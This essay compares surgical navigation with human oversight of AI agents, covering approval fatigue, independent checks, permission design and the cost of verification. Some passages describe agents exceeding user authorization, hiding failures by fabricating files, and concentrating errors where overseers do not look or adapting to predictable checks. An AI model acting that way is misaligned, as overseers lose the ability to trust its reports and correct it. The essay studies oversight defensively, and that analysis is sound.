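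Most surgeons say they do check. *Automation in Surgery* (Bahner-Heyne, Roettger and colleagues, 2009) surveyed 213 surgeons at 94 German hospitals, all experienced with navigation. During longer operations, 81.4% usually tested the system repeatedly, and 96.8% did so at least before especially critical steps. But 42 surgeons (19.6%) made no further checks after the initial calibration, and seven (3.2%) made none even before a critical step. Fifteen (7%) said they would follow the system if it contradicted their own judgement.

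The surgeons reported their own habits, so the true rates of checking may be lower. Heads of department also chose who received the questionnaire. On average, the surgeons were very confident that they would quickly notice a malfunction, and only ten expressed doubt. Nobody tested whether they would, and the Johns Hopkins results suggest that noticing a bad alignment is harder than it sounds. The surgeons also reported more time pressure with navigation than without it, which makes an extra check easier to skip.

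The surgeons in the survey did not think navigation was eroding their own skills, but they feared it would stop novices from developing any. They may be right, because a surgeon who learned to work without navigation can fall back on that skill. They may also be judging themselves more favorably than others, as people usually do.

A 2011 experiment tested the fear about novices. Twenty-one advanced medical students practised removing bone from behind the ear of an artificial skull, some with a navigation system that also stopped the drill near delicate structures and some without. The researchers expected students who had trained with the system to do worse when it was unavailable, but found no significant effect on how well the students acquired the skill. With so few students, the experiment was likely to detect only a very large difference. It also covered only a short period of learning,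 so it can't show how ten years with navigation affects an experienced surgeon.

Evidence from aviation points the other way. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) describes a study indicating that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the critical thinking they need in unexpected situations. Critical thinking is a different skill from the one the medical students practised. Someone might keep steady hands and a good knowledge of anatomy but lose the habit of asking whether what the screen shows makes sense.

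Mitchell and colleagues make the strongest claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from the work of the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983, in describing the "ironies of automation", that automation leaves people with less practice as well as less situation awareness. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and add a feedback loop. Tired overseers approve plans because the plans read smoothly. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents learn to produce smooth plans, which are even easier to approve without thought.

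They answer three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these are necessary, but argue that people seldom read them closely and may trust an agent more because it has explained itself. The Johns Hopkins comparison slightly supports this reply, as explanations there raised trust without clearly raising accuracy.

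The third objection is that better-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They add that training on people's preferences can't replace oversight, because people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when such answers make them less sceptical.

The replies show that the danger is plausible, but the slogan goes further than the evidence. Much of the research they cite concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than supervise an agent over months. The slogan also combines loss of skill with tiredness, which a break may cure without restoring lost skill. A better test would be to plant errors in agents' work and compare how many two groups of overseers catch at the start and after six months. One group would keep regularly doing the underlying task by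 hand. If both groups caught as many errors at the end as at the start, that would be evidence against the claim of lasting degradation.

Some checks depend less on skill than others. It takes years of practice to notice a subtle flaw in an agent's legal argument, but anyone can look on the court's website to see whether a case it cites exists. For work that needs expertise, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the task without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them, though they warn that an employer could misuse the results to judge staff.

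### Independent checks on an agent's work

Suppose an organizer asks an agent to email the slides to everyone who attended a workshop. Sixty people registered, but only 43 signed in. The agent uses the registration list, sends 60 emails and reports that all attendees have received the slides. Nothing in this report looks wrong, and if the organizer asks the agent whether it is sure, it will probably rely on the same list and give the same answer.

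The organizer can check the agent's work directly by opening the sent folder and comparing it with the sign-in sheet. Sixty messages for 43 people would be an obvious mismatch. The organizer should use their own login, because if the agent fetches the list of recipients, the check depends on the agent again. For a database, the equivalent is a read-only account. The sign-in sheet should also be a copy that the agent cannot edit, in case the agent has changed its version to match the emails.

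A raw action log is more independent of the agent than its summary, but less so than the sent folder. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing summaries with such logs to find where the agent's account differs from what it did. If ordinary software writes the log, the language model cannot embellish it, and the log may show a deleted file that the summary omits. But the log may record only that the mail service accepted each message, not that the message arrived. In Yin and colleagues' tests, some websites reported success but saved nothing, and a log would have recorded success there too.

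Another option is to write the tests before the work starts, based on the request rather than the agent's plan. The organizer might write, "43 recipients, all on the sign-in sheet, and nobody else". An agent that wrote its own test afterwards could easily check that all 60 people on its list had received an email, and the test would pass because the agent had made the same mistake twice. The same model may also misread "attended" as "registered" if it writes the test early, so a person should at least set the expected results.

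Writing a test before the work starts helps keep the test from being fitted to the work, but it still covers only what its author thought of. The organizer's test would pass if all 43 people received last year's slides, so somebody still has to open the attachment. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct once it passed its unit tests, which are small tests of individual parts of a program.

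A reviewer can look for problems that nobody thought to test. At first, the reviewer should receive the request, the sign-in sheet and the sent emails, but not the trace, which is the agent's account of how it did the job. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. This is another reason to hold back the trace until the reviewer has written down a verdict. The trace may then reveal harmful actions that the emails don't show. Even then, the reviewer may fail to recognize decisive evidence, as some of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* did.

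The reviewer may be another AI, which is cheaper and can examine every job. Hiding the agent's account from the reviewer removes one source of shared error, but if both are built on the same model, they may still read an ambiguous request the same way. A model from another company might do better, though different models learn from much of the same text. Agreement between them is not strong evidence on its own. Kaddour and colleagues' three models were usually wrong when they all made the same prediction about whether they would succeed at a coding task.

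The sensible way to choose an AI reviewer is to estimate its m, the share of the agent's mistakes that it misses. This requires real mistakes the agent has made, mixed with correct work, because a reviewer might catch every error that a person invents and still miss the ones the agent fails to notice. The sample also has to be fairly large. If a reviewer misses 4 of 20 past mistakes, the estimate of m is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%.

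## Deciding when to stop, verify or approve

When a check raises a doubt, someone has to decide how to respond. For example, a surgeon whose navigation screen shows the instrument in bone while the camera shows soft tissue can pause, test a landmark, register again or carry on without navigation. Each option has drawbacks, as does ignoring the doubt.

### When the screen and the anatomy disagree

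Pausing comes first because it has little downside. The surgeon holds the instrument still or withdraws it, and the patient spends a little longer under anaesthetic.

When the navigation and the camera disagree, the surgeon can touch several landmarks with the pointer to narrow down the cause. If the pointer is off at several places on the skull, the tracker or the alignment has probably slipped, and a new registration may fix it. If the skull matches but a vein on the surface of the brain does not, the brain has moved, and the surgeon needs a new image. If everything matches, the surgeon may have misread the anatomy, or the error may be larger deep in the head, where the pointer can't reach. A good match therefore doesn't justify dismissing what the camera shows.

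Registering again takes longer. The team has to reach the fiducials, which may by then lie under sterile drapes, or wait for a new scan if the hospital can do one in the theatre. Continuing without navigation, as the FDA advises when troubleshooting fails, needs no set-up time, but it takes away guidance where surgeons most want it and relies on skills they must have kept up. If that is too dangerous, the surgeon can end the operation early, which may leave part of a tumour behind or require a second operation.

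### A drill that stops itself

Under navigated control, a machine makes part of the decision. Before the operation, someone marks on the CT scan the region where the drill may work, leaving out the structures it must not touch. The system then tracks the drill continuously and switches it off at the border of that region.

Luz, Mueller and colleagues (2010) tested navigated control with medical students and newly qualified doctors on a simulated mastoidectomy. This operation removes infected bone from behind the ear, close to the facial nerve and a large vein called the sigmoid sinus. Seventeen people took part, but the researchers excluded three because of technical problems or for taking more than three hours. After two practice runs without the system, each of the other 14 drilled one artificial skull with it and one without. To raise the risk of serious injury, the researchers used skulls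 with the sinus in a different position from that in the practice runs. Sensors recorded any injury to the sinus.

| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| People who injured the sinus | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Average time | 64 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Reported workload (0 to 20) | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| Reported frustration (0 to 20) | 6.4 | 15.0 |
| Time to respond to a tone | 1,039 ms | 1,151 ms |
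| Questions about the anatomy answered correctly, out of 3 | 1.64 | 1.0 |

An experienced surgeon who did not know which skulls had been drilled with the system rated the quality of the drilling about the same with and without it, but thought complications less likely with it. Participants' heart rates were also lower with the system, which suggests less physiological effort even though they reported a higher workload. Three injuries without the system and none with it are weak evidence by themselves, because all three would still occur without it one time in eight if the system made no difference.

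People using the system did worse only on the situation awareness questions about the anatomy. They estimated the drill's distance from nearby structures just as well with the system as without it, and there was no significant difference in how well they recalled the steps they had finished or predicted the time remaining.

Much of the extra time and frustration seems to have come from false stops. The drill also cut out when the camera lost sight of it, and participants had to look up from the microscope to find out why. The researchers suggested that sounding a warning or slowing the drill might be less disruptive. In their later training experiment, they warned the students about the false stops.

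### A stop that shares the display's error

The automatic stop depends on the same registration as the screen. Suppose the border lies 3 millimetres short of the facial nerve, and a registration error makes the system place the drill 4 millimetres farther from the nerve than it is. When the system calculates that the drill is 3 millimetres away and stops it, the tip is already 1 millimetre inside the nerve, and the screen has shown a safe distance throughout. An error of 4 millimetres in the other direction would stop the drill 7 millimetres from the nerve and leave infected bone behind.

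A wider margin protects against larger errors but rules out more of the operation. In a mastoidectomy, the surgeon is supposed to remove as much infected bone as possible and uncover the nerve, so a 5-millimetre margin would interfere with this. No injuries occurred in the experiment, but it did not include deliberate registration errors, so it provides little evidence about what happens when the alignment is bad. A facial nerve monitor offers separate protection because it detects electrical activity in the facial muscles when something stimulates the nerve, regardless of registration accuracy.

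### When a request for approval shares the agent's mistake

An agent that asks permission before risky actions has a similar weakness if it decides what is risky. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user told the agent to cancel "my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent chose the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else.

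If the agent had first asked, "Cancel your job?", the user would have said yes. The agent calls it the user's job because it has read the situation that way, so the answer confirms only that the user still wants what they asked for. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy may not ask at all, just as the drill does not stop when the navigation system places it farther from the nerve than it really is.

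A better approval request would include facts from the system that the action will affect. Ordinary software could fetch the job's owner and starting time and print them beside the request, without the agent rewording them. A user who saw a colleague's name would then have a reason to refuse. A fixed rule outside the agent can also trigger requests, by holding every payment, deletion or outgoing email for approval, even if the agent classifies it as routine.

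An overseer who has a doubt has roughly the same choices as the surgeon. Pausing the agent causes little disruption unless it is partway through a set of changes. If it has changed 300 of 600 prices, stopping safely may also mean reversing those 300. Opening the price list to check it is the equivalent of touching a landmark. Re-registering would mean making the agent read its sources again, or starting a new session without the old assumptions, which would repeat some work. The overseer can also finish the job by hand, if they still know how to do it.

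### Confirmations, supervision and limits

Developers have tried several ways to divide decisions between people and software. OpenAI's browser agent Operator asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required them to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person to approve or reject an action, or hand back control so that the person can change the details first. A Singapore government framework recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, for unusual behaviour, and when an agent reaches a limit set by the user.

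Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes settings that allow an action every time, require approval for it or block it. For example, a user might let the agent read their calendar without asking but require approval for invitations. In Claude Code, users can also review and edit a whole plan before work begins. Claude Code originally asked for approval of every file change and system command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

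In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. Auto mode allows reading and ordinary edits inside the project, and a separate model decides whether to allow riskier actions. This model receives the user's messages and the proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which could sway its decision, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to asking the user for approval.

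Hiding so much makes the check more independent but gives it less information. For example, it cannot distinguish a job number that the agent looked up from one that the agent invented. When Anthropic tested the check on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the check let 17% through. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Asking an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, does not give it permission to overwrite the change's history.

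### How people respond to requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. The company had earlier reported 93%. Careful users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a high rate does not prove carelessness. But 62% of users have at some point switched off the requests or told the software not to ask again about a kind of system command, which suggests that many find the requests a nuisance.

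Anthropic also tested people's attention by hiring 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, for a coding study. It didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

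The obvious explanation is approval fatigue, in which repeated requests wear down people's attention. That would fit the programming study in which vigilance seemed to fade soon after a visible failure. However, people who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 requests, which would exaggerate the effect. The testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful throughout than ordinary users.

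Auto mode's check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. By the measure used earlier for two successive checks, the testers missed 110 of the 116 commands it let through, or about 95%. Using both would therefore have caught 943 commands, only six more than the automated check alone.

Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the commands were clearly dangerous. An earlier version of its automated check had missed a larger share of the 52 real actions, but that was a different sample. Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety software had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, so auto mode may not have caused the difference. Anthropic concedes that the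 automated check is arguably a step backwards for people who already review every action carefully, and the company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Experienced users let an agent run without approval more often, but they also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is cut off by the user.

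Anthropic sees this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but an interruption does not always mean someone has caught an error. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who wanted to take the next step themselves. People who no longer approve actions in advance also have fewer ways to redirect the agent besides interrupting it. The study did not measure how many errors experienced users missed.

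The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, and it does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that it may be stopping at the wrong moments. These questions can help when the agent is unsure, but they offer little protection when it is confidently wrong.

### Whether to ask less often

Mitchell and colleagues argue that designers should treat expert attention as scarce. They suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together, with separate approval for consequential actions. At those points, the software might prompt the overseer to state what evidence would change their mind, or offer several options rather than one to accept or reject. They also recommend enforced breaks, and shifts for long or high-stakes work.

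Anthropic's figures give this some support. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Of nearly a million actions by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would ask about twice in every 250 actions.

People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without having noticed any danger. A sound plan can still go wrong when the agent carries it out, and reviewing finished work in batches comes too late to stop an email the agent has already sent. Steps that are harmless separately can also do damage together. For example, copying customers' names into a report and then publishing it could leak private data. An overseer who hears from the agent only twice a day may know too little about the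 work to spot this.

Someone also has to decide which actions are irreversible. For the 0.8% figure, a model judged this by looking at actions in isolation, with little information about the systems around them. A customer's software might hold an email for review when it seemed to have been sent, or make a change permanent when it seemed reversible.

Reducing interruptions can also let more errors through. Auto mode's fast first filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions, or about 850, and missed 6.6% of the real actions that overstepped. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut the false alarms to 0.4%, or about 40, but raised the misses to 17%.

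Asking for approval less often makes sense when people can undo the action, because they are unlikely to read the hundredth request properly anyway. The case for fewer requests is much weaker for irreversible actions, because these seem rare enough that asking about each one need not wear people out. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person who approves the work should not benefit from its approval. An employer could check whether reviewers spend less time as the work gets more complex, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure.

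### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule can help decide whether to check an action before it happens. The check pays if

c < p × H × s

where c is the cost of the check, p is the probability of an error, H is the harm that an undetected error would do, and s is the share of errors that the check catches, or 1 − m in the earlier notation. The harm and the cost have to be in the same unit. If 2% of changes contain an error, each error takes eight hours to repair and the check catches 80%, the check is worth up to 0.02 × 480 × 0.8 = 7.7 minutes. The overseer should make a three-minute check, but not a fifteen-minute one.

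The other rows in this table use invented probabilities and losses too, except that the 13.6% comes from Anthropic's testers.

| Situation | Chance of error | Harm | Share caught | The check is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change, careful check | 2% | 8 hours | 80% | 7.7 minutes |
| Ordinary change, inattentive approval | 2% | 8 hours | 13.6% | 1.3 minutes |
| Routine command, careful check | 0.01% | 8 hours | 80% | 2.3 seconds |
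| Change that already looks wrong | 50% | 8 hours | 80% | 3.2 hours |
| Irreversible action | 2% | 500 hours | 80% | 8 hours |

Nobody can carefully check a routine command in 2.3 seconds, which is why it makes sense to ask for approval less often. The fourth row shows why a doubt should change the decision. Registering again before every step would waste time, but once the screen and the anatomy disagree, an error is much more likely and the same delay may be well worth it.

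False alarms also take time. If the check wrongly rejects one good change in ten and each rejection takes ten minutes to sort out, false alarms use up about one of the 7.7 minutes. A second check is worth less than the first because fewer errors remain. It is worth about 1.5 minutes if it catches 80% of the errors the first one missed, but about 12 seconds if it relies on the same evidence and catches only 10%.

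Whether an action can be undone affects when to check it as well as how long to spend checking. Suppose a bad change would cause eight hours of repairs, but someone who finds it the same afternoon can undo it in ten minutes. Checking afterwards then saves 0.02 × 0.8 × (480 − 10) = 7.5 minutes on average, almost as much as checking first, and the overseer can review several changes at once. If nobody can undo the action, a later check may show what went wrong but recovers none of the loss, so the overseer has to check before approving it.

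The probability of error is usually a guess, so it helps to try a range. With an error rate between 0.5% and 5%, a check before the eight-hour repair is worth between 1.9 and 19 minutes. A one-minute look is therefore worthwhile throughout that range, while a half-hour review always takes more time than it is worth. Some harms, such as cutting a patient's facial nerve or publishing medical records, can't sensibly be measured in hours. An average can also make a small chance of disaster look acceptable to people who would never knowingly take it. For actions that risk such harms, it may be better to block the agent and have a person do the work.

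The same rule applies to waiting. If an agent wants to pay an invoice tonight and the only person who can confirm the account number is away until tomorrow, the overseer should hold the payment if a day's delay costs less than the loss that confirmation is likely to prevent. A small late fee would usually be worth paying to avoid sending a large sum to the wrong account.

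## Where the comparison with surgery fails

The rule for holding a payment is arithmetic and doesn't depend on evidence from surgery, but other advice relies on that evidence more heavily. The warning about low error figures comes from registration, and the clearest evidence that guidance can hide things comes from surgeons steering a camera through a cadaver. Such advice applies to supervising an AI agent only to the extent that the two jobs are alike, and in some respects they are very different.

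### What makes an analogy good

An argument by analogy starts from known similarities between two things and concludes that they probably share another. Counting the similarities is a poor way to judge such an argument, as *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) shows. "Has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules among swans as "has the same length as" does among lines. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that lines of equal length do too.

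The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter tests in 1966. The two things should share observable features, those features should be causally connected to the result in the familiar case, and the other case should not be known to lack anything essential to the familiar one. According to the encyclopedia, her causal test is too strict. When Benjamin Franklin predicted that metal points would attract lightning, he listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, but he knew of no causal link between these properties and the attraction to points.

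The philosopher Paul Bartha asks what connects the shared features to the result in the familiar case, and whether any known difference removes something that connection depends on. In *Norton’s material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020), he calls the second question the key issue. A line of British court cases illustrates it. In 1932 the House of Lords held a ginger-beer manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle, in part because the customer had no chance to examine the contents. Courts extended the principle to a firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. They did not extend it to a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. The crane was about as similar to a bottle of ginger beer as the lift was, but the workman's chance to examine it removed part of the reason for the original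 ruling.

To put surgical navigation through the same test, one has to say why each finding holds.

| Surgical finding | Why it holds | What would stop it applying to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The display can go stale with no visible sign | The software works from an old scan, and the tracker cannot sense the tissue | The agent reads the live source at the moment it acts |
| A good fit does not show that the target is right | The software adjusts the alignment to the same points that it then measures | The agent had no chance to fit its work to the test |
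| Guidance can hide what lies around it | Following it uses up limited attention | The overseer does not need the guidance |
| A second look at the same screen adds little | Both looks depend on one registration | The second reviewer has separate evidence |

None of these reasons depends on operating on a body, so they may also apply to overseeing AI agents. But differences between the two settings can still weaken a finding or make it more pressing, and sometimes they call for a different lesson.

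### When nobody has settled what counts as correct

Agents often receive requests whose standard of success is partly a matter of taste, or which the user has not finished thinking through. In surgical navigation, by contrast, the error at the target is a real distance even when nobody can measure it, because the position of a carotid artery doesn't depend on what the surgeon believes. Surgeons can still disagree about how much of a tumour to remove, and some agent work has equally factual answers, such as whether an email went to a customer.

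The aquarium task took more than simple arithmetic because ticket prices varied from day to day. Among the people who noticed this, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found support for using the average, the highest and the weekend price. One of them also saw that the agent had returned only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably good enough. Several participants changed the request after seeing part of the result.

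This weakens the advice to check a landmark. A surgeon can test the navigation system by touching the bridge of the patient's nose because everyone agrees where the nose is, but an overseer who has not decided which ticket price to use has nothing to compare the agent's answer with. Writing down the expected answer in advance helps only if the overseer first decides what the question means. If they later change their mind for a good reason, a mismatch no longer shows that the agent made a mistake.

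Staleness is also a bigger problem when standards change. If a manager decides at noon to spare regular customers the price rise, an agent following the morning's instructions may read every file correctly and still raise those customers' prices. Rereading the price list will not reveal the mistake, so the overseer also has to reread the request before approving the result.

### Holding the instrument and reading about it

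A surgeon who guides an instrument by hand gets evidence from the patient with almost every movement, such as whether the bone resists. An overseer of an AI agent has to stop and open a file to get comparable evidence, and may not be at the screen. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another did not look at much of what the agent was doing "unless it is not working".

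The overseer therefore needs a deliberate check more than the surgeon does. But people who only read won't necessarily miss more than the surgeons who missed an optic nerve on the screen in front of them. Steering the camera was part of what occupied the surgeons, whereas a reader has free hands and can stop and reread a line.

Ordinary software can also compare this morning's price list with tonight's and mark every character that differs, whereas a surgeon has no complete list of what has moved since the scan. For changes inside a file, a full comparison should therefore replace the surgical habit of testing a few points and hoping the rest agree. But the comparison covers only the files someone includes, and it won't show an email the agent sent.

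### A system that describes its own work

A navigation system calculates a position and displays it without any explanation of why it is right. When a surgeon checks the system by touching the patient's nose with a pointer, the check does not change where the next error will be. An AI agent, by contrast, writes an account of its own work, and developers may have trained it on people's reactions to earlier accounts.

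Anthropic reported in 2026 that its agents had sometimes gone beyond what users authorized. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls AI behaviour that undermines human control a major challenge for safety testing. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent with the ability to predict inspections could confine its failures to work that an overseer is unlikely to inspect. They cite research in which agents hid failures by replacing sources they could not reach or by fabricating files.

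The problem can arise without any intention to deceive. Suppose a job has ten parts, errors are equally likely in each, and the overseer always checks the same two, catching 20% of the errors. If the developer then trains the agent on the overseer's verdicts, the errors may disappear from those two parts and remain in the other eight. The agent would then pass every check, which would look like progress, but the overseer would catch none of the remaining errors. An overseer who picked two parts at random for each job would still catch 20% of them.

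A surgeon can sensibly touch the same landmarks in every operation, because the registration does not adapt to the routine. An agent might adapt to its checks, so its overseer should vary them and keep some hidden from the agent. Fitzpatrick's proof about fit and accuracy doesn't cover this case, since it treats the errors in locating fiducials as random.

Unlike the marker in surgical navigation, an agent can answer questions about its work. An overseer can ask which assumptions are shakiest and which figures the agent had to estimate, and the answers have some value. They may be incomplete or false, so they are better used to decide what to check than to justify approving the work.

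### One person watching several agents

Surgical navigation normally involves one patient at a time. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight said they usually ran three. The developers' maximums were generally between three and eight, though one described giving small, separate jobs to 20 agents. Some developers didn't notice when an agent stalled or needed an answer, and some lost track of which agent was working on what.

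Dividing attention this way delays the discovery of mistakes more than one might expect. Suppose a developer spends five minutes with each agent in turn and notices every mistake as soon as they are watching the agent that made it. If mistakes are equally likely at any moment, a mistake goes unnoticed for an average of 3.3 minutes with three agents. With six agents, the average is 10.4 minutes, about three times as long.

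The assumption that the developer notices everything is also far too generous. Long and colleagues cite estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At 140 lines a minute, an agent left alone for 25 minutes could write 3,500 lines. Even reading 40 lines a minute, the developer would need nearly an hour and a half to read them, but has only five minutes. Agents also spend time waiting for tests and tools, so the real gap will often be smaller.

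Better displays help with part of this. Long and colleagues built one that shows which agents are waiting, what each is doing and which jobs depend on others. They tested it with 16 developers on short tasks. The developers completed work 63% faster with it and supervised one more agent at their busiest moment, and 14 preferred it to their usual set-up. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

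The surgical findings on attention matter more when one person oversees several agents, although none of those experiments asked a surgeon to watch several patients at once. Surgery also has no equivalent of two agents editing the same file, where each makes the other's copy out of date. The overseer should keep the agents' files apart or compare the versions before combining them.

### Rehearsing and undoing the work

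Cutting bone is irreversible, and Cho notes that an error of millimetres can be catastrophic in orthopaedic surgery and neurosurgery. Surgeons can practise on a model, but they can't learn from it how far a particular patient's brain will sink during the operation. An agent, by contrast, can often do the whole job on a copy first. The manager can let it change a duplicate price list, inspect the result, and use the duplicate only if it is correct.

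When an agent can work on a copy first, surgery's emphasis on verifying before each step is too cautious. The overseer can let the agent make its mistakes on the copy and check it once before it goes live. Working on a copy also exposes errors that no description of the plan would reveal, such as a formula that turns one price into zero.

Rehearsals have limits too. If the instruction is ambiguous, ten trial runs may all raise the retail prices, but their agreement won't show that those were the prices the user meant. The copy can also become outdated. If a colleague corrects a price in the live list during the rehearsal, replacing that list with the approved copy will erase the correction.

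Undoing an agent's action also may not reverse all its effects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats external impact as a separate problem in long tasks, because restoring a system does not reverse consequences elsewhere. If wrong prices go live at noon and the manager restores the old list at three, customers will still have orders placed at the wrong prices. To decide whether an agent's action is reversible, the overseer should ask who could act on it before anyone undoes it. The caution used in surgery still applies to publishing a price or sending an email.

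### Training and responsibility

The FDA judged that the benefits of surgical navigation outweigh the risks when properly trained surgeons use it on suitable patients. Most people who supervise AI agents have no training or licence for doing so. The FDA's conclusion therefore does not support the idea that agents are safe enough for anyone with an account to use.

Experience in a neighbouring field may not be enough to oversee an agent well. Mitchell and colleagues report that experts also rely too heavily on AI just outside their expertise, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. They recommend that employers assign oversight to people who can evaluate the output, and reward them for doing it well. Targets for the volume of work can instead reward poor oversight.

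Surgeons also have a strong reason to care about errors because, as Cho points out, they remain legally and ethically responsible however much the technology assists them. A person who clicks "approve" for an employer may feel much less responsible, though the studies of overseers did not measure this.

Still, a licence would not give an overseer everything they need. The manager of a small firm knows which customers pay wholesale prices and which one has a special agreement, but an outside expert in AI agents would not. Dissanayake and colleagues' results also suggest training people in the underlying work before the tool, though the groups were small.

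### Whether the surgical evidence is needed

A further objection is that the comparison with surgery is unnecessary, because researchers can now study people overseeing AI agents directly. Dissanayake and colleagues watched 36 people miss defects in an agent's code, and Anthropic measured how 1,053 testers responded to dangerous commands. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even with explicit warnings from a monitor, 56% accepted the malicious code. These results are more useful than an endoscopy experiment for deciding how to supervise an agent.

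The philosopher John Norton, whose theory Bartha discusses, sharpens the objection. In his view, a fact that covers both cases justifies an inference by analogy. Here the fact might be that a display cannot show a change that its underlying record missed. Anyone who knows this can apply it to an agent without hearing about brain shift. Bartha replies that in many good analogies the general fact is the conclusion people are trying to reach, so they can't start from it.

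Each of them seems right about part of the comparison. The general point about staleness is obvious once stated, and surgery adds little more than a vivid example of it. It is much less obvious whether people who follow an agent's trace will overlook damage elsewhere. Dixon's experiment gives a reason to suspect they will and a design for testing it.

Engineers can also measure errors more exactly in surgical navigation than in the work of agents. Using a plastic head with known targets, they can find, for example, an error of 1.5 millimetres at the fiducials and 3 millimetres at the target. Fitzpatrick's proof was possible because both errors are distances. Studies of agents more often record only whether a job was right or wrong, which makes it harder to tell how far apparent success differs from actual success.

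Surgeons have also used navigation in ordinary work for decades, and Spetzger and colleagues reviewed 874 real operations. Research on people who oversee AI agents, by contrast, is young. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most of the discussion is based either on narrow, controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks or on concepts and frameworks, and that it has become detached from practice.

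This defence of surgery is weaker than it looks. Planting a defect also gives researchers a known truth. In surgery, the known truth in millimetres comes largely from models and cadavers, and seldom from living patients. The proof about fiducials does not extend to software tests. Surgical navigation has long been in use, but researchers have not studied the people who monitor it extensively. Dixon's first experiment had 32 participants, fewer than Dissanayake's, and Cho says that how operators verify surgical systems remains comparatively underexplored.

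If a study of surgeons and a good study of agent overseers address the same question, we should therefore rely on the agent study. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, many analogies are meant only to show that an idea deserves investigation. Franklin, for example, ended his list of resemblances between lightning and electricity with the words "Let the experiment be made". Once someone has tested the idea directly, the analogy matters much less.

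A misleading analogy can also become entrenched and shape the data that researchers collect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns. Someone who sorted every agent failure into wrong alignment, stale record or wrong target might never ask whether the agent had adapted to the checks.

### Letting software do the checking

If people read too slowly and soon stop paying attention, perhaps software should do most of the checking. Considerable evidence supports this. Anthropic's automated check blocked most of the dangerous commands that its testers let through, and an AI judging X-ray alignments on its own scored higher than the people it was assisting. Software can also examine every job with the same care at any hour.

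The case for automating a check is strongest where the check needs no judgement. Mitchell and colleagues recommend running such checks before a person sees the work. A program can confirm that 43 emails went to 43 addresses on the sign-in sheet, or that no retail price changed. A person asked to count the emails would have less attention left for checking whether the slides were the right ones.

An automated checker that only issues warnings may achieve little, given the 56% who accepted malicious code despite warnings. For clearly forbidden actions, it makes more sense to let the checker block the agent. The drawback is more false stops, which frustrated the people using the self-stopping drill.

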